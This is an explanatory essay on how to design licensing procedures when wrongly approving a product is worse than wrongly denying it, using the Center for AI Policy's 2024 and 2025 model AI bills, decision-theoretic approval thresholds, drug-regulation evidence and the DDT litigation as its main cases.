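# Designing Licensing Decisions When Wrongly Approving Is Worse Than Wrongly Denying

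## Licensing, two kinds of error, and a dispute over a model AI law

A licensing procedure is the series of steps a public authority follows to decide whether someone may do a thing that the law forbids without permission. Governments use such procedures for new drugs, pesticides, nuclear reactors and tobacco products, and some campaigners and lawmakers want one for the most capable AI systems. The details vary, but the applicant usually files an application with evidence that the product meets the legal test. Agency staff, or a panel the agency appoints, study the evidence and make a first decision to approve, deny, or approve with conditions. Someone who objects to that decision may be able to make an internal appeal to a higher body within the same agency, and then appeal to a court.

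Suppose a company asks an agency for a license to sell a new weedkiller. The agency makes a *false approval* if it licenses a product it should have refused, such as one that then poisons the groundwater. It makes a *false denial* if it rejects a weedkiller that would have done no harm, leaving farmers with a worse or more expensive one. Any procedure will produce some of both errors because the evidence is never complete, and a change that reduces one often increases the other.

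For many products, the agency can correct either mistake later, because the company can return with better studies or the agency can withdraw the licence. But some wrong approvals are hard to correct. A long-lived chemical, for example, stays in the groundwater after its licence is withdrawn. When this makes wrongly approving a product worse than wrongly denying it, the agency should refuse at a probability of harm that it would accept in a product it could recall. The *approval threshold* is the highest probability of serious harm at which a regulator should still approve a product. The threshold determines only which decision is right. How often the agency reaches that decision, and whether its errors are wrong approvals or wrong denials, depends on the procedure, and lawyers have a few terms for its parts.

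The *burden of proof* is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence falls short. If the weedkiller company's studies are inconclusive, the agency must refuse the product when the company carries the burden and approve it when the agency does. *Standing* is the legal right to bring a challenge before an agency or a court. The company will normally have standing to contest a refusal, but a neighbour who wants to contest an approval may first have to show that the spray would reach the water in her well.

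An *appeal* asks a second body to change the first decision, as when the company asks the agency's review board to overturn a refusal. Appeals differ in how much the second body may reconsider. In a *fresh review*, which lawyers call review "de novo", it decides the question again from the start. The board reads the groundwater studies itself and may find the weedkiller safe even though the first panel did not. In a *deferential review*, the second body overturns a decision only if it was unlawful or unreasonable. A judge who would have licensed the weedkiller still leaves the refusal in place if the agency followed the law and had sensible grounds.

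Many of these procedures exist to protect applicants from wrongful denial. There is good reason to protect them, since they have spent time and money and are easy to identify, while the people a wrongful approval would hurt often don't yet know that the decision affects them. In 2024, an advocacy group drafted a complete licensing law for AI, which raised the concrete question of whether the same procedures suit a decision in which wrongful approval is far worse than wrongful denial.

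### The Center for AI Policy's bill of 2024

The Center for AI Policy was a small Washington nonprofit that campaigned for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. Its press release of 9 April, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), introduced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act and quoted its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, who argued that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully". The draft had gone online about a month earlier. The Center's web page *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), dated 11 March, offered it as a counterpart to one part of a 284-page action plan by the firm Gladstone AI. Model legislation has no legal force, but its drafters hope that legislators will introduce all or part of it.

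In *RTFB*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the draft section by section. By his account, it would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The draft sorted AI systems into tiers of concern. A system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, a common measure of computing effort) started out as low-concern, and its developer had to do nothing. The developer of a medium-concern system had to register its training plans, test the system every month, and stop training if it reached 80% on any of certain benchmarks. High-concern systems needed permits. A system was high-concern if it had a capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities were at or very near the frontier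 of the field.

A developer would have needed separate permits for the hardware, for training, for holding the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for deployment. Each application then took this route:

1. The Administrator appoints "AI Judges", who are human beings despite the title. Three of them, picked at random, review the application with help from private technical evaluators.
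2. The panel has 60 days. It can approve, refuse, attach conditions or ask for revisions. The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet the deadline.
3. The company can appeal to a board with a fixed membership, which considers the issues afresh when it sees fit.
4. If the company still has no permit, it can go to the courts.

The criteria gave the judges a lot of discretion. They would score each application on factors including the applicant's plan for insurance or other ways of reducing risk, its plan for detecting incidents, its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", and its resources and reputation. For deployment, they would also consider evidence that the system was "robustly aligned" (that it reliably does what its developers intend), plans for monitoring it and shutting it down, and the danger that it might spread by itself. Mowshowitz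 concluded that a developer who followed every rule would still not be entitled to a permit.

The drafters considered irreversible approvals in at least one place. For systems with published weights, the judges were to consider that such a system "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later proved dangerous. Anyone who has downloaded the weights keeps a working copy even if the permit is withdrawn. Under the same clause, the judges also had to consider the benefits of open development and could not decide automatically either way. Mowshowitz found this close to absurd, since a developer who gives the weights away can no longer trace, monitor or shut down the model, and so fails most of the deployment criteria.

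### "Multiple bites at the apple"

Mowshowitz liked most of the bill, including its hardware monitoring, rising tiers of precaution and permits, and he thought its drafters were serious people. But he objected that its decision process guarded against the wrong kind of error.

Mowshowitz compared the process to criminal law. A convicted defendant can appeal, but the rule against double jeopardy stops a prosecutor from retrying an acquitted one. This asymmetry is deliberate because punishing the innocent is considered the worse error, and the system accepts some wrongful acquittals to avoid it. The AI developer is in the defendant's position. It can lose before the panel and win before the board, or lose before both and win in court, so it needs to win only once. If nobody else can appeal, an approval at the first stage is final. Mowshowitz thought the top priority should be to "never let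 a model be trained or released in ...", yet the companies got "multiple bites at the apple".

As a remedy, he tentatively proposed giving companies "less stringent hurdles" and fewer attempts at them. Extra attempts make little difference to plainly safe applications, which pass at once, or to hopeless ones. They mostly help doubtful applications, on which competent reviewers disagree, and a regulator should worry most about these when mistakes are permanent. With a lower hurdle and a single attempt, a regulator could in principle approve as many models overall while wrongly approving fewer. The size of the effect depends on how often a second body reverses the first, and on whether it does so for good reasons.

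He also objected to random selection because it "introduces randomness that is bad for both business and risk". Two companies with similar models might get panels of different strictness. The company with the strict panel cannot plan, and the lenient panel may approve something dangerous. He also doubted that pass-or-fail grading by a random group would get developers to cooperate in the spirit of the rules, and he saw "no easy answers under a random system" to the problem of resubmissions. A company that has drawn three sceptics can file again and hope for a more favourable panel. Applying again to get a different decision-maker, without a safer product or new evidence, is called *resubmission shopping*.

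Mowshowitz's objection to repeated attempts is in tension with a fear he expresses elsewhere in his commentary. He feared that favoured insiders would get permits easily while outsiders, or companies the current administration disliked, would face refusal and delay. Because reputation was among the scoring factors, he could imagine officials using the process against Elon Musk. The ordinary remedy for a spiteful refusal is an appeal. Without appeals, and with vague criteria, the agency's head would have a power that nobody could easily check. Mowshowitz partly answers this by asking for well-defined safety and security requirements in place of scores, since a company can more easily accept a single attempt if it knows in advance what it has to show. His case against repeated attempts therefore depends on changing the criteria, and would be weaker applied to the bill as it stood.

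Other critics worried about refusals and official power, and hardly at all about wrongful approvals. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a ban on expression before it takes place. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had seen in his career. From their perspective, the appeals were among the few desirable parts of the design.

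### Robins and the second official

Mowshowitz asked on Twitter for others to read the bill, and one person, Jules Robins, did. Robins, whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted, came away with nearly the opposite impression of its structure. Robins praised a "structure with contention favoring" refusal, so that when people inside the system disagreed, the developer would tend not to get the permit. Robins also welcomed giving a second agency official, presumably the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, whom Robins names later, the legal right to challenge the agency's head for "not being cautious enough". Such a person is an *official challenger*, a public official whose job is to argue against approval or to appeal it.

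If Robins is right, the appeal ladder may be less one-sided than Mowshowitz thought, depending on what the Deputy could contest. If the Deputy could appeal a panel's approval of a particular model, the appeal board would have heard complaints about both kinds of error, and the comparison to a criminal trial would be much weaker. But if the Deputy could contest only the Administrator's general policies, the company would still have been the only party able to appeal a decision on its model. Robins's phrase about an incautious agency head fits either arrangement, but it fits the second slightly better because the random panels, not the Administrator, were to decide on permits. Robins was also unhappy with the limits on the Deputy's office, for example that confidentiality could stop the Deputy.

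The bill's provisions on the agency's general rules, rather than those on single permits, best fit the idea of disagreement favouring refusal. One clause that Mowshowitz quotes covered any new rule that made the definitions or scoring stricter. A court could weaken or strike down such a rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the Administrator had exceeded the powers of the office. This is a demanding *standard of proof*, a measure of how convincing the evidence must be. The Administrator also had to check every year whether the thresholds for high concern were adequate. Mowshowitz thought the check should also cover whether they were necessary, so that thresholds could loosen as well as tighten.

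These provisions made the rules easy to tighten and hard to relax, but they also gave a company that failed under them several chances to persuade somebody that it had passed. Robins and Mowshowitz may each have been right about a different part of the bill.

Robins had more general reservations. The scheme relied heavily on top officials who embraced the spirit of the task. It also assumed that frontier training needs a large stock of specialised hardware in one place, which might not remain true. And a developer might escape the stricter tiers by presenting a powerful model as a tool for one narrow job. Even so, Robins would have been "thrilled" with something like it after more work.

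### What changed in 2025

The Center published a new version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), the new draft covered far fewer developers. It exempted anyone who spent less than $1 billion on training, and anyone who made narrow AI with limited applications. Exempt developers did not have to apply for a license, so they could not be wrongly denied one. The threshold also moved in the direction Mowshowitz had asked for, since he had thought the 2024 draft's lowest computing threshold was too low.

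The larger change was to make third-party audits mandatory. The 2024 draft let the agency demand an audit as one precaution among several. The 2025 draft required independent private auditors to certify that a developer's safeguards were sufficient to prevent catastrophic outcomes before the developer could get a deployment permit. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing the permit. Green-Lowe called this "putting a second pair of eyes on the largest AI systems".

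This bears on Mowshowitz's objection because requiring two approvals has a different effect from allowing an appeal to a second examiner. When the auditor and the agency must both approve, one can still refuse what the other wrongly approves, so false approvals fall, whereas when a company needs approval from only one of several bodies, each added body makes approval more likely. Requiring both approvals helps only if the auditor's judgment is independent. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can quietly drop one who seems likely to refuse, resubmission shopping moves from the agency to the private market, where it is harder to see. The Center's announcement mentions no judges, appeal board or Deputy Administrator, though an announcement of that length could easily omit parts that survived.

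In *Model Legislation* (2025), a web page for congressional offices, the Center for AI Policy's staff admitted that their draft was ambitious compared with what Congress was then discussing, and called it "something like the minimum set of policies" that would give humanity a reasonable chance. Soon afterwards, Jakub Kraus announced in the Center's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the organisation was closing for lack of funds. Congress had passed neither draft. An Illinois act has since adopted the audit idea in another form. It requires an auditor to report on a frontier developer's compliance and internal controls, and the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report, according to a July 2026 summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

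### Five design choices

Anyone drafting a licensing law has to settle the points on which the two drafts and their readers differ, starting with the burden of proof. The Center wanted developers to show before release that their safeguards were good enough. Lawmakers can also divide the burden by stage. In a federal bill that the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarised in July 2026, a developer facing an emergency order over an imminent catastrophic risk may ask for a quick hearing, where the government must justify the order.

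A licensing system also has to settle which decisions can be appealed and how thoroughly a second body reviews them. The Cato Institute (2026) argued that the government should publish its reasons for any restriction on a frontier model and let industry and scientists criticise and appeal it. This followed the Trump administration's use of export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, as recounted by the Center for American Progress. The proposal is a sound protection against false denials, but it applies only to restrictions, so the government would not have to defend a decision to let a model go ahead in the same way.

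Standing rules determine who besides the company can challenge a licensing decision in court. A pesticide or a reactor threatens the people who live near it, but a catastrophic AI failure might hurt almost everyone, and American courts are wary of plaintiffs whose injury the whole public shares. Lawmakers can write a wider right to sue into the statute, or appoint an official like the Deputy Administrator to object on the public's behalf.

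In the 2024 draft, the effect of the panel's make-up depends partly on who appeals. Randomly chosen panels will be inconsistent, and the fixed board above them can even out the differences only in the cases that reach it. If only refused companies appeal, the board will correct refusals by unusually strict panels but never review approvals by unusually lenient ones.

Repeat applications are hard to restrict because most would be legitimate. Under the 2024 draft, a developer had to apply again whenever it substantially changed the model or its user base, so the agency would have routinely seen the same companies. A ban on reapplying would therefore block improved and safer versions, but without a limit, a refused company could make a small change, call it a new model and draw three new judges.

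## How sure a regulator should be before approving

The right procedure depends on how much risk the regulator should accept. The regulator can use simple algebra to calculate an approval threshold from the harm of wrongly approving and the harm of wrongly denying.

Suppose the agency thinks the weedkiller has a probability *p* of poisoning the groundwater. A false approval costs *L* and a false denial costs *C*, both in the same unit, such as money or years of healthy life. If the agency approves, it is wrong only if the product is harmful, so its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it refuses, it is wrong only if the product is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Approving is better when

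*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* < *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the approval threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false denial, it is about 9%, and at 100 times it is 1/101, or about 1%. Once *L* is far larger than *C*, an agency that doubles its estimate of the harm should roughly halve the risk it accepts. Two officials who agree on what the groundwater studies show can therefore disagree about the licence, because one thinks a poisoned aquifer is ten times worse than the other does. The burden of proof separately determines who has to show that the risk is below the threshold.

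### Larger, irreversible, or harder to see

People who want strict licensing often call a harm catastrophic, irreversible and hidden all at once. These properties have different effects on the decision.

The size of the harm goes straight into *L*. A very large harm lowers the threshold even if someone could eventually repair the damage.

The word "irreversible" has two relevant senses. In the ordinary sense, a harm is irreversible if nobody can restore what was lost. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, pointed out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. Irreversibility in this sense is part of how serious a harm is, so *L* already includes it. Economists call a decision irreversible if it gives up the chance to act on later information. That is a reason to delay, which the formula above leaves out because it assumes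 the regulator cannot postpone the decision.

A hidden harm can do more damage than a visible one because nobody stops it. If contamination takes twenty years to show up, the agency's power to withdraw the licence does little to limit the damage. Officials may also work hardest to avoid the error that people will notice, even if the other error does more harm. In that case, the agency is using the wrong threshold for approval.

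### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible decisions in 1974, as did Claude Henry. Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein retells it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it later, but they cannot reverse a decision to log it. So when they don't yet know what the forest is worth, preserving it has the extra benefit of letting them decide once they know more. The OECD, which credits the idea to both 1974 papers, says this benefit exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn.

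An example shows how this changes a licensing decision. A product brings a benefit of 10 in each of two years if it is safe, and causes a single loss of 1,000 if it is unsafe. The chance that it is unsafe is 1%. The regulator can approve it now, or wait a year for tests that will show whether it is safe.

| Decision | Result if safe (99%) | Result if unsafe (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
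| Approve now, with no way back | 20 | −1,000 | 9.8 |
| Wait a year, then approve only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Approve now, withdraw after a loss of 100 | 20 | −100 | 18.8 |

If the decision were now or never, the regulator should approve, because approving now is worth 9.8 and beats refusing forever. With *C* at 20 and *L* at 1,000, the threshold is just under 2%, and the product meets it. But waiting is worth slightly more, at 9.9. Because the regulator can reconsider later, refusing today forgoes only one year's benefit of 10. Using 10 instead of 20 for *C* lowers the threshold to just under 1%, which the product narrowly fails to meet.

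The gain from waiting is only 0.1 here because the risk is so close to the threshold. If the chance of harm were 2%, approving now would have an expected value of −0.4, while waiting would be worth 9.8. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) compares two ways economists measure the gain. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's measure is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. In the original example it is 9.9, because without the tests a product with one year of benefits left would not be worth approving. Investment economists use the net gain over acting now, which is 0.1, and a regulator needs this figure to decide whether to delay.

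The last row of the table has the same 1% chance of harm, but immediate approval is worth almost twice as much as waiting. A regulator who can detect problems early and withdraw the product should let people use it and monitor the results. Defenders of a strict threshold therefore have to show both that the worst case is severe and that withdrawal would come too late or would not work.

The example favors delay in one respect because it assumes perfect tests. If the tests pass every safe product but also pass one unsafe product in ten, waiting is worth 8.9, and approving at once is better. If the agency spends the year on paperwork and learns nothing about safety, the public just loses a year of benefits.

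### The case that wrongful refusal is worse

Everything so far assumes that false approval is the worse error. The best-known challenge to that assumption comes from drug regulation. In 1962 Congress began to require drug companies to prove that a new medicine was effective as well as safe. In a 1973 cost-benefit study of the change, the economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active compound never sold before) introduced each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

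According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in a libertarian magazine, Peltzman also concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective drugs less common. He put the cost to consumers of weaker competition at $50 million a year, and the net cost of sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented at $300–400 million a year.

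Comparing the years before and after a law can overstate the law's effect. Chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries, or companies might have become more careful on their own after the thalidomide disaster. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on the study in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Later economists used British drug companies as a control group to separate the law's effect from other causes.

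Even if Peltzman's figures are right, they measure the cost of delay better than the benefit of preventing disasters. Delay causes losses every year, so they will show up in a decade of data. A disaster with a 1% chance in that decade will probably be missing from the data, whether or not the law made it less likely. The study is therefore good evidence that *C* is large for ordinary medicines, but weak evidence about technologies for which most of the expected loss comes from an event that has never happened.

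*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983), by the engineer and lawyer Peter Huber, explains why lawmakers might underestimate the harm done by refusals. It criticizes Congress for making new products pass a licensing test while leaving old ones on the market under looser standards. Cleaning up an old hazard costs identifiable people money, and they complain. Keeping out a new product only loses an opportunity, because industry stays away from the field and consumers never know what they could have had. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from the free-market foundation FEE, makes the same argument about officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Newspapers write about the victims when officials approve a bad drug, but the people who die because officials rejected a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard".

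An agency that sees only the victims of wrong approvals is likely to be too strict, but this doesn't show which error is worse. If a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong denial, officials may behave as if it did a hundred times as much. The bias can also run the other way, since a company that is refused a licence will complain loudly, while people who drink slightly contaminated water may never connect their illness with a licence.

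Huber also argued that most new products replace old ones, so the regulator should compare the two. At the time, the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate and allowed saccharin, while Canada did the opposite, so one country had banned the safer product. The FDA also banned a plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink. Exploding glass bottles had been injuring tens of thousands of Americans a year, but the law did not let the agency consider this. *L* should therefore be the harm a product adds to what people would otherwise suffer, and *C* should include the harm from the old product they will keep using. This correction is sound for sweeteners and bottles, but it helps less with a new kind of catastrophe, because no existing product carries a comparable risk.

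### Precaution on all sides

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the law professor Cass Sunstein raised a more general objection to regulators who simply try to avoid risk. He rejected the strong version of the precautionary principle, under which the authorities should restrict an activity until someone shows that it is safe. He rejected it because doing nothing is also risky, not because it was too strict. A regulator who applied it consistently would have to forbid every option, including refusal. People think the principle gives clear advice because they fear losing what they have more than they regret missing a gain, so they notice a new drug's side effects and forget the disease it would treat.

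The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) sorted versions of the precautionary principle by strictness in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, taking the 1992 Rio Declaration as the weak version. The declaration holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The most extreme version forbids an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, which amounts to an approval threshold of zero. The weak version is compatible with the formula, since both weigh the consequences of wrongly approving against those of wrongly denying. A threshold of zero makes sense only if no benefit could compensate for any chance of the harm. Even then, Sunstein's problem returns if refusing also carries some chance of catastrophe.

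In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) was open to treating the two errors differently. He accepted extra precautions against both irreversible and catastrophic harms, and proposed that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should in effect buy an option to prevent it later. He also asked them to count what the option costs.

### Error rates for 25 diseases

Drug trials are one area where researchers have estimated both costs and worked out how strict the test should be. Regulators conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial, whatever disease it treats. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what rate would do patients the least harm for each of 25 leading causes of death. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, had already set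 out the method in a working paper:

1. The drug either works, by a set amount, or does nothing and has side effects. Before the trial, each is equally likely.
2. Approving a useless drug costs each patient 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). This is an estimate of the average harm from medical treatment in the United States.
3. Refusing a drug that works costs each patient the severity of the disease. The researchers estimated severity by adding deaths to years lived with disability, and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.
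4. The trial also has costs. Some participants take a useless drug, and if the drug works, all other patients wait longer for it.
5. A computer then finds the trial size and pass mark that give the lowest expected cost.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
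| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These figures come from the working paper. The final article by Isakov and colleagues gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. By either set, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lenient for milder ones.

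The regulator should approve a drug unless the chance that it is useless exceeds a threshold, which the formula gives. The percentages in the table are instead the chance that a useless drug passes. For pancreatic cancer the threshold is 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), or 91%. A regulator who accepts these figures should approve even a drug that is probably useless, because the patients are dying and have little to lose by trying it. For prostate cancer the threshold is about 42%. Both thresholds are far above 1%, because a useless drug with ordinary side effects is not a catastrophe.

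The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works, before the trial, from 50% to 60% raises the best error rate from 27.9% to 51.2%. They use the same figure for side effects in every disease, so the model excludes the possibility that a drug turns out to be unusually deadly.

If false approval is 100 times as bad as false denial, the same equations imply that the regulator should set a threshold that only about 42% of effective drugs would pass in a trial the size of the one for pancreatic cancer. In a trial the size of the one for prostate cancer, about 87% would pass. A strict threshold therefore need not mean refusing most good products if the applicant can produce more evidence, but it excludes more of them where good evidence is hard to get.

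The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods for drug trials, which combine trial results with earlier evidence. It had offered such guidance for medical devices since 2010, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). But a statistics blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), expresses some disappointment that the first approach in the draft still calibrates trials to the rate at which useless drugs pass. Using earlier evidence also does not by itself adjust that rate to the severity of the disease.

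### When a refusal is irreversible

A refusal is irreversible to the extent that a later approval can't restore what people lost in the meantime, even though the agency can easily change its decision. A patient with pancreatic cancer who dies during the delay gains nothing from the eventual approval. Vaccines in a pandemic are a similar case. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economics paper, estimates that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, to the wider economy as well as to health.

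A delay can also keep a product off the market. Huber imagined a perfectly safe pesticide that would earn its maker $19 million but needed $20 million of tests, so the company would never apply. In the two-year example, waiting is better than approving by only 0.1, so if there is much more than a 1% chance that the applicant will give up during the year, the regulator should approve immediately.

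Sometimes approving and refusing both have irreversible effects. Refusing to license a nuclear reactor may keep a coal plant running, and some of its emissions will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Sunstein wrote that such problems involve "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and concluded that the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side. The value of waiting then favours whichever choice leaves more room to change course, which may not be refusal.

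### The argument over frontier AI

The simplest case for a low threshold in AI concerns model weights. A company can patch or withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights, a problem the 2024 bill's drafters had noticed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month from one website. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would therefore allow full release only if the remaining risk is acceptable both for the original model and for versions that someone has stripped of safeguards or trained to do harm. If the risk exceeded a red line, the developer would suspend the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

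In the two-year example, a company that offers a model only through its own service may be in the last row of the table, where it can stop after a small loss. If the company publishes the weights, it is in the first row. A regulator could reasonably allow the service but refuse to let the company publish the same model's weights.

But a refusal prevents little harm if equally capable weights are already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts tests OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about the practical know-how needed for biological weapons work, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Huber's point about substitutes applies here too, because *L* should include only the harm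 that a release adds.

The weakness of this argument is that every developer can use it in turn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable. If ten releases each add a 0.5% chance of disaster, each stays below a 1% limit, but together they create a risk of almost 5%. A regulator who judges each model against the last one also needs to limit the total risk.

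People also disagree about the probability of harm, often by far more than about the threshold. In a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, the physicist Max Tegmark argued for something like an FDA for AI. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, suspected that the leading companies wouldn't release a model that seemed likely to threaten the US government. The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, which carried the same debate, contrasts Tegmark's support for a moratorium until there is broad scientific consensus and public support with Ball's emphasis on experimentation and competition. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) adds that the calculation should include the harms regulation itself creates.

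If Ball is right about the companies' caution, dangerous applications will be rare, and most of the applications a licensing system catches will be safe. If nobody can put a number on the danger, a regulator can't decide using the threshold formula alone. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses such decisions, potentially including some about AI, and describes simply eliminating the worst case as tempting but problematic.

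Competition is one reason to doubt that companies will hold back. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) modelled two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, where the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe would hurt both equally. Each rival expects the other to deploy if it waits, so it expects the same risk of catastrophe either way, and even a very large catastrophe gives it no reason to wait. Both deploy earlier than would be best for their combined welfare. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm or sharing the winner's prize.

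The result assumes that holding back does nothing to reduce the shared danger. An earlier model, which Tan discusses, found that mutual restraint could be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeded the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the earlier model describes a choice made before the race has begun. Tan's own model supports both sides of the debate over licensing. It explains why companies might not wait voluntarily. It also explains why one country's refusal might gain little time if a foreign rival goes ahead, since a licence can restore the value of waiting only among the rivals it binds.

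Delay is also useless unless someone learns how to make the systems safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. The scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. Developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all computing power went into safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months, and the developer would need at least 17.2 months to get under the cap, out of the 30 it has, including the extra year. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and if it is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises.

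One policy in Gan's model puts safety research first, then repeats the normal path of development on the larger computers available by then. At the lowest productivity for which this policy fulfills both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. An 8% risk is far below 75%, but still eight times the threshold for a harm 100 times as bad as a false denial. A monthly cap also allows more risk than it may seem to, since 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. Some of that risk comes from models already in use, so it continues even if the developer pauses.

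In Kaivanto's model, the regulator should refuse when a wrong approval would be far worse than a wrong refusal, approve when the reverse is true, and choose "wait-and-monitor" in between. The regulator can do this through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial whose limits on length and scale keep the possible loss small while everyone learns. The middle zone disappears if the available tests can't distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones. The trial also has to come before any release of a model's weights, because a sandbox can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

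## The burden of proof: who must show what, and for how long

A regulator can use an approval threshold only if it can estimate the probability of harm. Often nobody can, and the rules of proof then decide the case. Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The *duty to produce evidence* is the duty to put forward enough material for the agency to consider a question at all. The *duty to persuade* matters if the agency is still unsure at the end. The result can also depend on the standard of proof and on the *default outcome*, which is what happens if the agency does nothing or can't decide.

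Suppose the weedkiller company has monitored eight wells for two years and found a trace of the chemical in one. A neighbour fears for her own well, which nobody has tested. Each of the four rules can decide the case by itself:

| Rule | Version under which the company wins | Version under which it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to produce evidence | The neighbour must bring test results, and she has none | The company must test every nearby well, and it has not |
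| Duty to persuade | Experts are evenly split, and the agency must show danger | Experts are evenly split, and the company must show safety |
| Standard of proof | Experts are 90% sure it is safe, and "more likely than not" is enough | Experts are 90% sure it is safe, and the agency requires 99% |
| Default outcome | The agency misses its deadline, and the licence takes effect | The agency misses its deadline, and the product stays off the market |

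When the company carries the burden, the standard of proof follows from the approval threshold. A regulator that approves a product only if the chance that it is unsafe is at most 1% should require 99% confidence that it is safe. "More likely than not", the usual standard in civil lawsuits, is right only if wrongly approving and wrongly denying are equally bad.

A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it, because it can't get a licence otherwise. If the agency must show danger instead, the company may be better off not doing the research. This may be true even if the agency can refuse any product with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, although in principle that rule could lead to the same decisions as putting the burden on the company.

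### DDT

American pesticide law is the fullest example of a burden of proof that stays with the seller after approval. A pesticide must be federally registered and must meet the safety standard for as long as it is on sale. Until 1964, the government had to register even products that failed the standard. It registered them "under protest", left them on the market, and reported the violation to a prosecutor. Congress then replaced this system with a procedure for cancelling registrations.

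In October 1969, the Environmental Defense Fund and other groups asked the Secretary of Agriculture, who then registered pesticides, to cancel all registrations of the insecticide DDT. Cancellation was slow. After the Secretary issued a notice, the seller could demand review by a scientific committee and a public hearing, and the product stayed on sale until the final order. The groups therefore also asked for a suspension, which takes a product off the market during the proceedings if it is an "imminent hazard". The Secretary began cancelling some uses, said he was still studying others, and didn't answer the request for suspension.

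In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. William D. Ruckelshaus* (January 1971), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, treated this silence as a refusal that it could review. It also held that the government had to issue a cancellation notice whenever there was a "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety, and that the manufacturer then had to prove its product safe. The Secretary had already found that large doses of DDT caused cancer in test animals and that nobody knew what small doses did to people, which was enough to require a notice. DDT's benefits might still justify keeping it, but the Secretary had to weigh them after a public hearing.

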